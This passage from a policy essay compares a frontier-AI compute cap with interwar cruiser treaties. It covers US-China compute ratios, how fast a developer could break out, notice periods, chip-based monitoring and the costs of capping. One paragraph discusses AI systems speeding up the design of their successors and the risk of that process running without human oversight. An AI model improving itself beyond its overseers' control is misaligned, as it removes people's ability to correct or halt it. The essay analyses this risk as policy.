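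Rivals that reached the cap would still compete on how many systems they ran. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. If both had equally capable models, the United States could run roughly nine times as many copies, in research, business or the armed forces. This makes a cap much easier for an American government to accept. A cap that didn't also limit total numbers would leave China with equally good systems but far fewer of them, which is close to the second place that Salib says China will refuse. China might then ask for a ratio, as Japan did for cruisers.

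The American advantage would also be smaller if China could combine its chips and rival American companies could not. If four companies split the American total equally, each would have a little over twice China's computing power. Parrack treats this as a serious objection, along with a failure of export controls.

### Moving quickly past a cap

Japan needed new turrets and months in dockyards to turn the *Mogami* class into heavy cruisers. An AI developer just below a cap would already have the chips, the staff and a partly trained successor to its current model, and might exceed the cap just by letting a training run continue. If the cap were 10²⁶ operations, a million H100s, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, could complete a run ten times that size in about 29 days.

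Inspectors who read the records every three months could therefore arrive after the model was finished. By then the developer could have copied it to other sites, so destroying the original cluster would not remove it. Daley says a system that detects the run at this stage "provides information, not a warning". Daley proposes that the chips report on a run while it is under way, with a rapid procedure for challenging anything suspicious.

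Notice periods offer some protection against a country that leaves openly. The Washington treaty required two years' notice. Finke recommends four months for a compute cap, so that signatories could respond if a country outside the agreement began building a frontier data centre. Four months would work less well against a signatory that wanted to exceed the cap itself, because its data centres would already be built. It could prepare during the notice period and start training on the day it left the agreement.

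A fixed end date creates the same temptation. Finke warns that developers who expect a cap to lapse could use its last months to prepare. Britain and the United States began four large cruisers in December 1936, just before a stricter size limit took effect.

Governments could lengthen the warning in two ways. One is to dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they reject this option because it would also take away safe uses of AI. The other is to set the cap far below the dangerous level, so that a developer would need a much larger run, or several, to get there. A cap just below the dangerous level would preserve the most useful systems but allow the fastest breakout.

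Unlike cruisers, capped AI systems could help design their successors. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If a treaty had frozen models at the August level, they could still have improved the methods for building the next ones. Kaplan wants limits on the pace of AI mainly to prevent this process from running without human oversight. To slow breakout, a cap would have to be set below the level at which systems become good at AI research, which some have already reached.

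### What a capped developer would lose

A company that capped itself alone would first lose the customers with the hardest problems. It could keep those who wanted a cheap, reliable system for routine work, just as *York* and *Exeter* could still patrol trade routes. It might also lose researchers who wanted to work on the most capable models. If it fell far behind, someone else would be building the world's most dangerous system, and the company's cap would no longer limit that system.

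A country's loss from a rival's breach would depend on how soon it noticed the breach and whether it could catch up. If the American government kept its chips, it would have a large reserve of computing power. Nine times as much computing power offsets about two years of inferior algorithms if algorithms improve threefold a year, and about 15 months if they improve sixfold. If the United States discovered a Chinese breach within six months and could use its full computing power at once, it would have a good chance of recovering its lead. China would have no such reserve if the United States broke the cap, so the same cap would be riskier for China.

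This calculation fails if an early lead makes it easier to pull further ahead. A rival whose AI was already speeding up its own research could gain more in six months than the capped country expected, and it might use the new system to interfere with that country's response. Daley argues that a leader who expects a durable advantage has no incentive to accept even monitoring. A rival's overweight cruiser posed no comparable danger. Britain learned of *Gorizia*'s extra weight years late and lost very little by the delay.

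Whether the bargain lasted would also depend on how useful capped systems were to the countries that kept it. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control works most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. AI is a poor candidate by that standard, but a cap would not take away the systems people already use. Scher and colleagues' proposal would keep current models available and let companies keep developing specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars.

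Companies would also have more computing power to sell. In the example by Dean and Larsen, cutting the share of computing power used to make models more capable raises the share that serves customers from 19 per cent to 51. A company could use the extra computing power to lower prices or let its models work longer on each task. For a few years, that might be worth more to most customers than a new model. Investors who had paid for the chips in the hope of much more powerful systems would be less satisfied.

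Governments would be more tempted to exceed an AI cap the more benefits it denied them. Finke assumes that governments would expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial and lasting increase in economic growth. Italy and Japan exceeded the cruiser limit even though an extra thousand tons offered no comparable benefit.
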